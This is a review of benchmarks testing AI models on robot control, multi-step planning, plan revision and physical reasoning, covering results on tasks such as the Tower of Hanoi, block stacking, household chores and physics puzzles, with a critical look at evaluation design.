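Average success fell at each lower level. Seven of the researchers wrote programs using the same functions, which succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched them at the lowest level. The comparison favours the humans because they could run and debug their programs before the test, whereas the models had to get theirs right the first time.

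Ready-made functions make some failures easier to interpret. Before extra training, a small model called Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a program to stack a red cube on a green one. The program looked up both cubes, moved the hand above the green cube and opened the gripper, but never picked up the red cube. The supplied functions handled vision and motor control, so the error was a step the model had left out. After the researchers trained it with exact state and ready-made functions, its success on this task rose from 4% to 44%, even though the test used imperfect vision.

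The same functions can hide other weaknesses. Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, object to household tests in which the agent can issue a command such as "teleport to the desk". In their own test, the agent chooses how many metres to move and how many degrees to turn. One task is to find an object, approach it and point the centre of the view at it. The best of 15 models, OpenAI's o3, succeeded about 35% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. In a separate planning task, where the agent could call ready-made navigation, most of the commercial models succeeded more than half the time. A test with teleportation would have missed the trouble with moving and aiming. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the numbers are out of date.

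Feedback can make up for much of what models lose without ready-made functions. In other trials, Fu and colleagues let the models see what their program had done and write another, without resetting the scene. Error messages and printed values helped most models. Adding camera images made the results worse than text alone, but they improved when a separate vision model described in writing what had changed. With those descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with low-level functions as with ready-made ones.

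Raw images probably hurt performance because of a weakness in the models at the time. When Berman and colleagues replaced images with written descriptions, older Claude models did better, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models were evidently using information in the images that the descriptions left out.

Fu and colleagues also built an agent that combines feedback, several candidate programs per turn and a library of nine helper functions. Using only low-level functions, it matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The library came from successful programs that the twelve models had written for these same seven tasks. The functions are general, such as choosing a grasp from above, but because they came from the tested tasks, the result is weaker evidence about new tasks.

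### What a pointer and a compass add

Berman and colleagues compared control interfaces over a wider range of tasks, from balancing a pendulum to steering a four-legged robot. Under *direct control*, the model chose each low-level action. Under *programmatic control*, it wrote a Python program to choose them. It could also give high-level commands to a trained policy, or train its own policy.

With a robot arm, models did worst when they controlled it directly. In household tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove, they received images and force readings and replied with seven numbers to move the hand. The simulator did not pause here, because a stationary arm can wait without falling over. Most models almost never succeeded. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%).

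The researchers then gave the models a cursor, a small red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The models could move it and ask which object lay under it and how far away that object was. On ten of the tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts). Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects hardly helped, although they contained similar information. On the four-legged robot, a compass reading of the robot's heading improved navigation for every model the researchers tested.

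The 6% result therefore badly understated what Mythos Preview could do with an arm. Much of its trouble was in judging where the hand was relative to the object, and the cursor removed part of that trouble by giving the information directly. The cursor is not entirely realistic, however. A real depth camera could measure the distance, but naming the object would require recognition software, which would sometimes be wrong.

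Newer models have replaced all those in Anthropic's study, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. LIBERO now looks much easier. *Embodied First Exam* contains 64 tasks from a newer version of LIBERO, but only two remained in the core set after easy and already solved tasks were removed.

No single interface is best for every task. Nearly all the models Anthropic tested did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller by hand. But in a pinball-like game invented for the study, GPT-5.4 did poorly through the other interfaces yet was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy. Testing only its handwritten programs would have ranked it too low.

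A soccer task in *Embodied First Exam* shows a similar effect from computing resources. The agent controls two humanoid robots joint by joint. In one version it has a graphics processor, a training library and fast copies of the match to train in. Across the Standard and Realtime settings, the agent trained a policy in 17 of 20 attempts at this version and won four, all with a trained policy. It won none of the 20 attempts without these resources. In the Standard Setting, GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with them and lost 3–13 without them. The two versions also differ in their instructions, so the comparison cannot show which resource mattered most. Still, any claim about whether a model can play robot soccer needs to specify the computing resources it had.

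### Supervising a trained policy

When a trained policy is available, the language model's job changes from moving the arm to judging the policy's movements. Berman and colleagues paired their language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed a movement at each step. The language model could accept, change or replace each proposal.

Every language model did far better on LIBERO when supervising MolmoAct than under direct control. They all still did worse than MolmoAct alone, because they interfered with a policy that could already do the tasks. Mythos Preview, the best at direct control, was a worse supervisor than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often.

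A high score for such a pair can therefore be weak evidence of the supervisor's ability, since a model that accepted every proposal would receive MolmoAct's score. To separate the supervisor's contribution from MolmoAct's, the researchers wrote three new tasks that MolmoAct never solved alone. On these, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted proposals about as often as before. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted far fewer and did somewhat better than MolmoAct, although they often could not repair the movements they had rejected. Only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. Each model had just 36 attempts, so the ranking is uncertain. But the design is sound, because it includes cases where the supervisor should accept the policy's advice and cases where it should not.

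### The harness and the single attempt

Wang and colleagues also ran the strongest models in each other's harnesses, on the same 456 Standard tests, and the ranking changed with the harness. In Codex, OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra solved 34%, Gemini 4 Argon 29% and Claude Opus 5.5 26%. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both solved 25%, and GPT-6 Astra solved 22%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to models run in another company's harness. Each harness supports only its own company's format, so Wang and colleagues had to translate requests through an adapter, which could have reduced GPT-6 Astra's successes. Other differences come from the harnesses themselves. Google's Antigravity CLI ends the session when the content filter blocks a reply, while Codex sends the request again. This may partly explain why Gemini 4 Argon did better in Codex than in Google's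 own software.

At list prices, GPT-6 Astra's average Standard attempt cost about $27, roughly four times as much as an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Nobody has compared the three on equal budgets.

Luck can also affect results from single attempts. In the run without a success signal, GPT-6 Astra solved about one in six of 188 tests that it had failed the first time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 64 Standard tests that GPT-6 Astra failed, and some of these may reflect chance rather than ability. GPT-6 Astra's overall lead is much more certain than any claim about a single task, but the gap between the other two, 114 solved tests against 110, is too small to rank them.

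The choice of tasks may also bias the results. GPT-6 Luna, which screened the tasks, belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra. If the same tasks are easy for both models, the screening removed tasks that GPT-6 Astra would have solved and kept some that would have been easy for its rivals, which would make GPT-6 Astra's lead look smaller than it is. The screening also lowers every agent's score. The 34% score covers only the hard tasks left after screening, and the same agent would score higher on the full exam.

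## Testing multi-step planning

GPT-6 Astra's unfinished furniture assembly counts as a failure on a long task, but it gives little reason to doubt the agent's planning. The steps were in the right order, and the agent ran out of time only because the bolts were slow to fasten.

A *long-horizon task* has many dependent steps, and earlier actions constrain later ones. A one-armed robot that has to put milk in a closed fridge must open the door before it picks up the carton, because afterwards its hand is full. The agent has to find a valid order of steps, execute each step, and revise the plan when a step fails. A success rate for the whole task combines these abilities, so a tester who wants to measure planning has to isolate it.

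### How small errors multiply

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that step *i* succeeds, given that all the earlier steps did. An agent with a valid plan and no second chances completes an *n*-step task with probability

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If an agent has the same probability *p* of making each move correctly, given that the earlier moves were correct, it completes an *n*-move task with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per move, it completes a three-move task 86% of the time, a nine-move task 63% of the time and a 31-move task 20% of the time. To have a 50% chance of completing the 31-move task, it needs about 97.8% per move, and for a 90% chance it needs about 99.7%.

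Success therefore falls steeply with length even if the agent never makes a planning mistake. If *q*(*n*) is the probability that the agent's plan for *n* steps is valid, then *P* = *q*(*n*) × *p*ⁿ, and a curve of success against length shows only the product. A tester can separate the two factors by giving the agent a correct plan, which leaves only execution to test, or near-perfect execution, which leaves mostly planning.

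Revising the plan can matter more than either. Suppose the agent notices every failed move and can retry it once. If each try succeeds 95% of the time, each move succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chance of completing 31 moves rises from 20% to about 93%. This assumes that the failure does no lasting damage, as it would if a ring rolled off the table, and that the second try is independent of the first, which is false if the gripper misses the same handle in the same way each time.

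### The same scene with more steps

*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, varies the number of steps in a task, where each step moves one object to one place. For example, "put the carrot on the plate" becomes "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate", and so on up to ten placements. Of the 145 tasks, 138 have a shorter or longer version in the same scene.

Three of the study's ten systems are especially useful here. The first is a trained policy that receives the whole instruction at once. In the second, the simulator gives the same policy one correct placement at a time, checks exactly whether the placement is done, and has the policy try again if it is not. Instead of a trained policy, the third system, GPT-Policy, uses GPT-6 Astra, which chooses one movement command at a time and looks at a new image before choosing the next. The table pools the benchmark's three sets of tasks.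 The "predicted" rows show each system's success rate on single placements raised to the power of the number of placements.

| Placements | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy with the full instruction | 85% | 27% | 7% | 0% | 1% |
| Policy with exact plan and checks | 80% | 65% | 43% | 11% | 3% |
| Predicted from 80% | 80% | 64% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-Policy | 90% | 86% | 76% | 52% | 39% |
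| Predicted from 90% | 90% | 80% | 72% | 58% | 33% |

GPT-Policy's success falls from 90% to 39% as tasks get longer, which is close to what a constant 90% success rate per placement would predict. The fall is therefore no reason to suspect that planning deteriorates with length, though it doesn't prove that the planning is perfect, since the scenes and objects also change with length.

With exact plans and checks, the policy does no planning, yet its success rate still falls faster than *p*ⁿ predicts as tasks get longer. This is probably partly because longer tasks contain harder placements. In one set of tasks, the single placements involve only a carrot or a spoon, and eggplants appear only in longer tasks. The policy also gets stuck, and may spend so much time moving aimlessly around an object it cannot pick up that it never reaches the later ones. Even a curve steeper than *p*ⁿ is therefore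 weak evidence of poor planning.

The table's best evidence about planning is the difference between its first two rows. On tasks with two placements, the policy succeeds 27% of the time with the full instruction and 65% when it receives one correct step at a time. The arm and its motor skills are the same in both cases, so the policy must have trouble turning a two-part instruction into two actions, because the demonstrations it learned from mostly show a single placement.

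*LADDER* also tested language models on planning without a robot. Given an image and an instruction, the best models listed exactly the right placements for 93.1% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 91.7%. The models were worse at keeping track of progress. When shown a frame from the middle of an attempt and asked which placements were complete, the best model got every answer right in 70.8% of frames, and GPT-6 Astra in 53.2%. This measure is harsh because errors compound, as they do in a long task. A model that judges each of five placements correctly 93% of the time gets all five right only about 70% of the time.

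The planning scores are high because the plans are easy. An instruction that names each object and its destination already contains the plan, and only 47 of the tasks prescribe an order. *LADDER* is therefore a good test of how task length affects execution, but a poor test of whether an agent can work out the order of steps.

### Towers, locks and cubes

Puzzles make the order of steps matter. *Embodied Playground*, released by Chen and colleagues in October 2026, contains 410 task environments, many of them classic puzzles that a robot has to solve physically. In the Tower of Hanoi, the robot moves five rings between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger ring on a smaller one. The 40 boards each come in versions for three robots, and their shortest solutions take 1, 3, 9 or 31 moves.

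The lock tasks use a Kongming lock, a wooden puzzle of six interlocking pieces that come apart only in certain orders. The robot may have to insert or remove the last piece, called the key, or handle the whole lock. Cube tasks include solving a Rubik's cube scrambled with 5, 10 or 15 turns (a half turn counts as one). Other tasks include household sequences and a large group in which the robot fires balls at targets with a spring launcher.

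Running all 410 environments is expensive, so Chen and colleagues selected 100 tasks for their main results. The selection favours simple grippers, and its tasks for robot hands with fingers are among the easier ones. The tasks form five suites, which count equally towards the overall score. An agent attempts every task under four conditions, for a total of 400 task-condition pairs. In the Hanoi tasks, these conditions differ slightly in positions, masses, friction and lighting. For the Rubik's cubes and the locks, only the lighting changes. An agent that reads exact object positions from the simulator, as GPT-6 Astra did here, therefore faces almost the same problem four times.

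Pass@1 is the success rate on the first valid attempt, and Pass@2 is the rate of success within two. Each attempt starts with a fresh scene and a new agent session, so an agent cannot carry over anything it learned on the first try. GPT-6 Astra scored 13.80% on Pass@1 and 19.94% on Pass@2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29.22% and 35.85%. The counts behind the Pass@2 scores are as follows:

| Suite | Pairs | Solved by GPT-6 Astra | Solved by Claude Opus 5.5 |
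| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | 136 | 35 | 36 |
| Tower (Hanoi) | 84 | 35 | 55 |
| Lock | 64 | 9 | 20 |
| Cube | 48 | 1 | 5 |
| Home | 68 | 11 | 17 |

Opus 5.5's published percentages do not match these counts. For the locks, 20 of 64 is 31%, but the paper reports 45.63%, which would be 29.2 successes. Every task has four conditions, so weighting cannot explain the difference. The counts give Opus 5.5 an overall Pass@2 of about 31.7%, not the published 35.85%. GPT-6 Astra's percentages match its counts, and Opus 5.5 leads with either set of figures.

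Opus 5.5's lead here reverses the order in *Embodied First Exam*, where GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead. The agents ran at different reasoning settings, "extra" for Opus 5.5 and "high" for GPT-6 Astra, and Opus 5.5's successful Hanoi attempts took an average of 38.5 minutes of the one-hour limit. An audit by Chen and colleagues also found that in most of GPT-6 Astra's failures, the task description had left out a relevant rule or tolerance. The result is good evidence that long physical puzzles remain hard for both agents, but weaker evidence about which one plans better.

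In the Tower of Hanoi, a coding agent can find the moves easily, but executing them is harder. Five rings on three pegs have only 243 legal arrangements, so a short program can search them all for the shortest solution, which takes 31 moves. For each move, the robot has to grasp a ring, carry it over the pegs and lower it into place. The one-hour limit leaves less than two minutes per move, including the time the agent spends thinking.

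GPT-6 Astra's results by type of board fit this explanation. On five boards with a standard gripper, which need 1, 3, 9, 31 and 31 moves, it reached 50% on Pass@2. A flawless planner that completed each move 88% of the time would score the same. On boards where the robot had a dexterous hand, GPT-6 Astra reached 9.38%, although these boards need just one or three moves. By the same calculation, it completed a move with the hand about 6% of the time. A one-move board requires almost no planning, so something other than planning must cause the low score.

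Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison of reasoning or of robot bodies, because the groups contain different boards. The four boards used with the hands were also used with the gripper, so comparing those boards one by one would be much fairer, but the published rates combine them with others.

The lock and cube results are harder to interpret. Finding the order for a lock requires reasoning about which piece blocks which, and a program cannot search the possibilities without first modelling the shapes. But 97 of GPT-6 Astra's 115 failed lock attempts involved forbidden or excessive contact. If an agent squeezes a piece too hard on the first step, the attempt doesn't show whether it knew the second. The Rubik's cubes have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra solved none of them, and most of its failed attempts broke a constraint of the fixture that holds and turns the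 cube.

### A course planned in one go

Another way to isolate planning is to prevent the model from reacting. In Berman and colleagues' "one-shot course", a model guides a simulated four-legged robot through an L-shaped hallway. A trained walking policy moves the legs, so the model only sets the robot's speed and direction. The model gets an overhead map of the hallway and must write the whole sequence of commands before the robot moves. It gets no camera image and cannot correct the commands along the way.

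Models generally struggled on their first try at a course, but all of them improved after a few practice runs on it. Claude Mythos Preview did well after a single example, and the Opus models improved more gradually. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning one particular sequence and were not yet general planners.

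The course doesn't test perception, but it still tests execution as well as planning. A robot that turns five degrees too far and then walks ten metres ends up almost 90 cm to one side, and nobody can correct it on this course. A model with the right route but a slightly wrong estimate of how far the robot turns per command would fail, and practice would improve its results for reasons unrelated to planning. The harder course has more places for such errors to add up. Asking the model to draw its route on the map before choosing any speeds would show whether the route itself was wrong.

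Another task tests the opposite skill. The robot can see its goal, but invisible walls block the direct path, so the model has to infer a wall when the robot fails to advance and then try another route. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% and Opus 4.7 only 3%, even though Opus 4.7 was much better at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn. An agent can therefore get better at correcting a movement while getting worse at changing its route. Both models are several generations old, so the scores matter less than the difference between the two skills.

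### Revising the plan

Microsoft's *AsgardBench* tests whether agents revise a plan based on what they see. It has 108 household problems of 12 types in AI2-THOR, a simulator of home interiors. The agent starts next to the objects it needs and has a few ready-made actions, such as picking up, putting down and cleaning, so it hardly has to navigate or control an arm. Each turn, it proposes a complete plan, but the simulator carries out only the first step. The agent then receives new images and a signal showing whether the step succeeded.

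The same instruction can require different plans depending on the scene. An agent told to wash a mug may find it dirty, already clean or full of coffee, and the sink may be full of other things. An agent that writes one plan and sticks to it will often fail. Most of the models Microsoft tested more than doubled their success rates when they got images instead of text descriptions of the scene, which suggests they were using the images to plan. Their common mistakes included trying to clean a mug that was not in the sink, repeating an action that had no effect, and losing track of which steps they had completed.

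The success signal makes revision easier because the agent does not have to judge from the images whether a step worked. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) identifies this judgement as the weakest point of systems in which a language model directs a trained policy.

*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 870 household tasks. The agent chooses actions such as "open" or "pick up", and the same rule-based program carries them out for every agent. The program makes only the mistakes that the testers plan, such as a slipped grasp or a drawer that opens only halfway. After each action, the agent gets images but no message about whether the action worked. Some instructions also leave out what needs doing, so an agent told to clean the dishes that need cleaning has to find out which ones are dirty.

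GPT-6 Astra did best of the ten models, completing 42.1% of the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash was second, with 27.7%. Ten people using the same controls completed 95.4%, so the tasks and controls are fair. Because the program does the physical work, GPT-6 Astra's failures must come from what it saw, decided or remembered.

To find out which, Wei and colleagues gave the models one kind of exact information at a time. Telling GPT-6 Astra the true state of every visible object raised its success rate by 2.1 percentage points, while telling it whether its last action had worked raised it by 6.8 points. For every model, the second gain was at least three times the first. These results show that a reliable check after each action is worth building, but they don't establish whether the models are worse at seeing or at judging whether an action worked, because the two kinds of information differ in how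 directly they bear on the next decision.

The planned mistakes provide a cleaner measurement of recovery because each of the 180 tasks with a planned mistake has a twin that is identical except that the mistake never happens. GPT-6 Astra solved 72.8% of the twins and 59.6% of the tasks with the mistake. Having to recover therefore lowered its success rate by about 13 percentage points, much less than its overall gap with human performance. Smaller models lost fewer points, but only because they failed most of the tasks even without the mistake.

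Many of the remaining failures happened because the agent lost track of whether the task was done. About 30% of GPT-6 Astra's failed episodes ended because it declared the task finished too early, and the rest ended when it ran out of actions. If each episode had ended the first time the goal was met, its success rate would have been 11.7 percentage points higher. In those cases, the agent had met the goal without recognising it, then either continued until it ran out of actions or undid its own work.

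Wei and colleagues then built a harness to address these failures. It keeps a list of unfinished requirements, compares images from before and after each action, and limits how often the agent can repeat itself. With Qwen3.8-27B, the open model they used to develop the harness, the success rate rose from 18.5% to 37.3%. The list and image comparison alone added 5.4 points and the limit alone added 3.9, but together they added 18.8. Without the limit, the list and image comparison led the agent to keep checking until it ran out of actions. GPT-6 Astra gained only 4.8 points, probably because it already recovered from most failures.

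### Household chores

Household suites combine all these demands, and results differ greatly depending on whether the agent must carry out the physical actions itself. About half of the tasks that Wei and colleagues designed take place in scenes from BEHAVIOR, the project behind BEHAVIOR-1K, a suite of 1,000 everyday activities. GPT-6 Astra completed 49.0% of the tasks in these scenes, or 54.2% with the improved harness, while people completed 95.0%. These are not scores on BEHAVIOR-1K itself, where no shared program carries out the actions and a robot can also fail by dropping things.

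In the household sequences that Chen and colleagues built, the agent must control the robot itself. One sequence, which has 13 separate conditions to meet, requires a mobile robot to clear a writing desk, put away books and stationery, close the drawer and leave a colleague's belongings alone. In another, the robot has to unload a dishwasher and push the rack back in before it can close the door. The Home suite has four such sequences and five tasks about tidying a bookshelf. GPT-6 Astra solved none of these nine tasks under any test condition, even with two attempts. All 11 of its successes in the suite came from shorter tasks that test precision or timing, such as hanging up a mug or stopping a rolling orange.

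The gap between 49% and zero suggests that physical control, not planning, is the first obstacle when GPT-6 Astra does chores. But the two sets of tasks are different, and if an agent fails to pick up the first book, the test can't show whether it would have remembered the colleague's things. A tester could check this by running the same 13-condition desk task twice, once with the agent controlling the robot and once with a program carrying out the agent's decisions.

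## Testing physical reasoning

An agent can choose an action that cannot work, even if a program carries out every decision perfectly. *IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thin plate lying flat on a table. The gripper's fingers cannot get under the plate, so a grasp from above fails however well the arm moves. Most people would slide the plate until part of it sticks out over the table's edge and grasp it there. A uniform plate 20 cm wide tips once more than 10 cm of it is over the edge.

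*Physical reasoning* here means using geometry, forces and causal effects to choose actions. A model that can explain why the plate tips knows some physics, but to reason physically it must also think of sliding the plate and choose a suitable distance. The difference was large in *EmbodiedLab*, which tested three models on 27 experiments in a simulated laboratory. When the models were given the instrument readings as text, they computed the right answer in 96% to 100% of the experiments. When they had to obtain the readings with a robot arm, they succeeded in 0% to 48%.

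A written physics exam is a poor substitute for a test with a robot, but failures in a robot test can be hard to interpret. An agent that drops a plate may have misjudged its balance or gripped it badly. Test designers try to separate these causes by giving the agent exact object positions, supplying ready-made movements, or scoring the reasoning and the movement separately.

### A block that has to be turned

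*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) uses building blocks because even a few cubes can pose hard problems of balance. A simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper has to build 51 structures in MuJoCo from cubes 4 cm wide. Each task specifies where the centres of certain cubes must end up but leaves the cubes' orientation free, and the cubes must stay in place.

In the T-block task, one cube stands on the ground and two more sit side by side on top of it, so each upper cube's centre of mass is directly above an edge of the bottom cube. An object topples if its centre of mass is not above the area that supports it, so an upper cube placed even a millimetre too far out will tip over. Pressing the two upper cubes together does not help, because their inner faces move apart as they topple.

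The solution is to turn the base by 45°. Half the diagonal of a square of width 1 is √2/2, or about 0.707, so the base's corners reach 0.707 to each side. This leaves a margin of 0.207, which is 8.3 mm for these cubes. The base narrows towards its corners, so the nearest edge is about 5.9 mm away. In a sample observation from the test, a placed cube is about 2 mm from its target, so the margin is large enough for such errors. Smaller turns help too. At an angle θ, the base reaches 0.5/cos θ, so a turn of 20° gives a margin of 1.3 mm. An agent that experimented with turning the base would have a fair chance of noticing that it helps.

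In another task, the robot must place four cubes with their centres north, south, east and west of a point, so close together that the cubes would overlap unless turned. The same 45° turn makes them fit, but it leaves no room for the gripper's fingers beside the last cube, so the robot has to nudge that cube into place.

### Overhangs, counterweights and scaffolds

Other tasks depend on how far a stack can extend over an edge. *Overhang* (Paterson and Zwick, 2007) describes the classical stack of identical blocks, with one block in each layer. The top block can stick out by up to half its length beyond the block below it.

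Now suppose that the top *i* − 1 blocks balance exactly over the right-hand edge of block *i*. The centre of block *i* itself is 1/2 to the left of that edge. The centre of mass of all *i* blocks is the average of *i* − 1 blocks at distance 0 and one block at distance 1/2, so it is 1/(2*i*) to the left of the edge. Block *i* can therefore stick out by 1/(2*i*) beyond whatever is below it. The total overhang of *n* blocks is

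½ (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*n*)

which is half the harmonic sum. For three blocks this gives 11/12, or about 0.92 of a block. Every joint in this stack balances exactly, so a robot has to leave some margin. If it uses only 90% of each permitted offset, three blocks reach 0.825.

Three blocks can overhang a table by a full block length if two of them share a layer (*Maximum overhang*, 2007). One way is to place the bottom block halfway over the table's edge and centre one block on each of its ends. The outer block reaches out by 1, and the inner block is a *counterweight* that stops the bottom one from tipping. The stack balances like the T-block standing on the edge of a table, with the same margin of zero. With four blocks, the best overhang is about 1.168 block lengths, compared with 1.042 for the simple stack. The general problem is still open, but *Exact Spinal Optima and Numerical Bounds for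 the Single-Root Maximum Overhang Problem* (2026) gives exact results for stacks in which one block per layer carries the load.

A counterweight has to be heavy enough and far enough back. Suppose a block's centre is a distance *d* beyond the edge that supports it. Its inner end is then 1/2 − *d* inside the edge, and *k* equal blocks piled on that end hold it down if

*k* (½ − *d*) ≥ *d*

One counterweight allows *d* up to 1/4, and two allow 1/3. A one-armed robot cannot hold the block in place while it fetches a counterweight, so the block falls. The robot therefore needs a *scaffold*, a spare cube that temporarily props up the block.

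The leaning tower in *BuilderBench* requires both scaffolds and counterweights. The finished structure has seven cubes in the tower and two on the ground. After building the base, the robot puts a scaffold beside it, rests an overhanging cube on both, adds counterweights and then removes the scaffold. It repeats these steps for the third layer, using a scaffold two cubes high. If the robot removes a scaffold one step too early, the tower collapses, so the agent has to predict the balance of every intermediate structure as well as the final one.

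In the maximum-overhang task, the robot has five cubes but target positions for only three. The agent has to work out that the other two belong in the structure and where they should go.

### What the models built

Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all at their highest reasoning settings. The models received the exact position of every cube as text and could command whole movements, such as picking up a cube and placing it at a given point and angle. The researchers tested each model with a single episode and also with Reflexion, in which it had three episodes and kept notes on what had gone wrong. Because of the cost, they ran each combination only once.

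They classed a task as easy if a straightforward series of pick-and-place moves would solve it, so stacking ten cubes counts as easy. On these 23 tasks, the Reflexion agents averaged over 90%. The paper describes the results on the 27 hard tasks inconsistently. The abstract reports that the agents could not solve any of the non-trivial tasks, and the main text mentions a single exception. The most specific account is that Gemini 3 Flash with Reflexion solved two hard tasks and that every other agent solved none. The paper plots these results without a table of scores, so two out of 27 is the best available figure. (The two groups also add up to 50 tasks, not 51.)

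*AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, follows Claude Opus 4.6 through the T-block task. The model's notes give some idea of what went wrong. After a cube slid off, it correctly described the half-overlap as marginal, but then proposed that the two upper cubes might steady each other, which is wrong for the reason given above. After the third episode, it concluded that two cubes out of three was the most anyone could achieve. It mentioned "angling" a cube only as an unlikely possibility.

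Another task required two cubes to float in mid-air, which the robot can achieve by gripping both at once. Claude Opus 4.6 instead planned to test for an invisible platform, although the cubes had already dropped to the ground in its first episode.

Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is exploration. The agents kept choosing whatever they expected to succeed immediately and almost never acted just to learn. That fits the notes, but the test also gave them little room to explore. An episode in the paper's three-cube example lasts 18 simulated seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated 2.8 seconds per placement, so the agent gets about six placements in each of three episodes. The hard group may also contain a few tasks that nobody has solved, because the designers deliberately included some structures they could not build themselves.

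These models are now several generations old. A public leaderboard exists, but no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 seem to have appeared. The closest recent test is probably *BrickBench* (2026), in which both models design brick assemblies that must be stable and free of collisions. No robot has to build the assemblies, so the test covers balance calculations but not scaffolds or the order of construction.

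### How much a random player can solve

Simulated puzzles without a robot have a longer history. PHYRE, released in 2019, consists of two-dimensional scenes in which the agent places an object and the simulation then runs. For example, the agent might have to drop a red ball so that a green ball ends up touching a blue one. The agent acts only once per attempt and has no robot to control, so the whole difficulty is in predicting a chain of collisions.

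In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues adapted PHYRE and five other simulators for models that take images and text. The others include I-PHYRE, where the agent removes blocks at chosen moments, a billiards simulator, and the games Angry Birds and Cut the Rope. They labelled the objects in the images and limited the available actions. In PHYRE, the agent picks one of 25 grid cells and one of five ball sizes, for 125 possible moves. The researchers also ran a player that chose moves at random.

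In I-PHYRE, OpenAI's o3 solved 82% of the puzzles within ten attempts, but the random player solved 63%. In PHYRE, o3 solved only 23%, but that was almost three times the random player's 8%, so it is better evidence of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse than the random player in PHYRE, and most of the 17 models, especially the open ones, did not beat the random player overall.

The scores also give little evidence that the models learned from their failures. In PHYRE, o3 solved 2.9% of the puzzles on its first attempt and 23% within ten attempts. Ten independent attempts at the first-attempt rate would solve 25%. Because some puzzles are harder than others, independent attempts would do slightly worse than that, so o3 may have learned a little.

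GPT-4o-mini scored 100% in billiards with no apparent reasoning about spin or angles. It hit the ball at full power along the most direct line to a pocket. The table always started in the same arrangement and the model's replies hardly varied, so once this approach worked, it kept working. The best models solved 41% of the levels in Angry Birds and 26% in Cut the Rope, compared with 65% and 41% for a human player.

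Xu and colleagues also asked the models to predict the outcome of each action before taking it. This seldom improved results on harder puzzles and often worsened them. Some predictions were correct as descriptions, but the models still chose an angle or a moment that did not produce the predicted result. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

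### What ready-made skills can hide

*KinDER* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with the planning and learning methods that roboticists already use. Its 25 environments are built around five challenges: spatial relations, moving several objects without grasping them, using tools, fitting objects into tight spaces, and keeping a moving system under control, as when carrying a full cup. The layouts vary at random, and most methods receive the objects' exact positions instead of having to find them in images.

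Simulating forces can give a robot more ways to complete a task. In one pair of environments, the robot has to put an object on a spot that something else may be blocking. The simpler version models positions and collisions but not forces, so the robot has to pick up the obstacle and move it first. In the version with forces, the robot can push the obstacle aside with the object it is already holding. An agent that always clears the spot first will also succeed, but more slowly.

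Huang and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight of the environments, with 250 episodes for each combination. The table shows four of the methods on the six harder environments. The classical planner searches over combinations of skills that engineers wrote for it, such as picking up an object. The language model, GPT-5.2, uses the same skills and is given worked examples. The two trained policies learned from demonstrations and have no ready-made skills. One is a VLA, and the other is a *diffusion policy*, which generates motions by gradually removing noise from random ones.

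| Environment | Classical planner | GPT-5.2 with examples | VLA | Diffusion policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press a button, sometimes with a stick | 99% | 44% | 53% | 10% |
| Place an object on a blocked spot, with forces | 8% | 7% | 50% | 33% |
| Pull an object out of a crowd with a hook | 1% | 1% | 43% | 0% |
| Move a box and two objects to a table | 46% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Put an object on a tight shelf | 100% | 55% | 2% | 13% |
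| Sweep five objects into a closed drawer | 3% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The planner had the highest average over the eight environments, at 57%, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2 with examples and 32% for the VLA. Its results vary widely by task. It almost always presses the button and fills the shelf, moves the box and its two objects a little under half the time, and rarely succeeds where the robot has to push, pull or sweep things. Where it does well, the engineers had in effect done much of the physical reasoning when they wrote the skills. GPT-5.2 fails on the same pushing and pulling tasks, so its low scores there may mean only that no available skill could do the job.

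The planner also fails more often as problems grow. It succeeded 99% of the time with one button to press, 26% with three and never with ten, while its planning time rose from 1.5 to 38 seconds. If it had an independent 99% chance of pressing each button, it would press all three 97% of the time, so the drop probably comes from the growing number of combinations to search.

The VLA's 43% on the hook task is the most surprising result, since the flat, simplified graphics look nothing like the images it was first trained on. Training on about a hundred demonstrations of the task presumably taught it a motion that often works. Testing whether this counts as physical reasoning would require changing the physics, but *KinDER* mainly varies the layout.

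### Understanding, planning and doing

*IMBench* contains 35 tasks in robosuite, each of which requires the agent to infer a fact before it can succeed. In the plate task, the agent must infer that no grasp from above will work. Other tasks involve catching a rolling ball after it bounces, toppling a row of dominoes to reach a forbidden target, balancing a rod on a narrow ridge, or pushing objects aside to find what is behind them.

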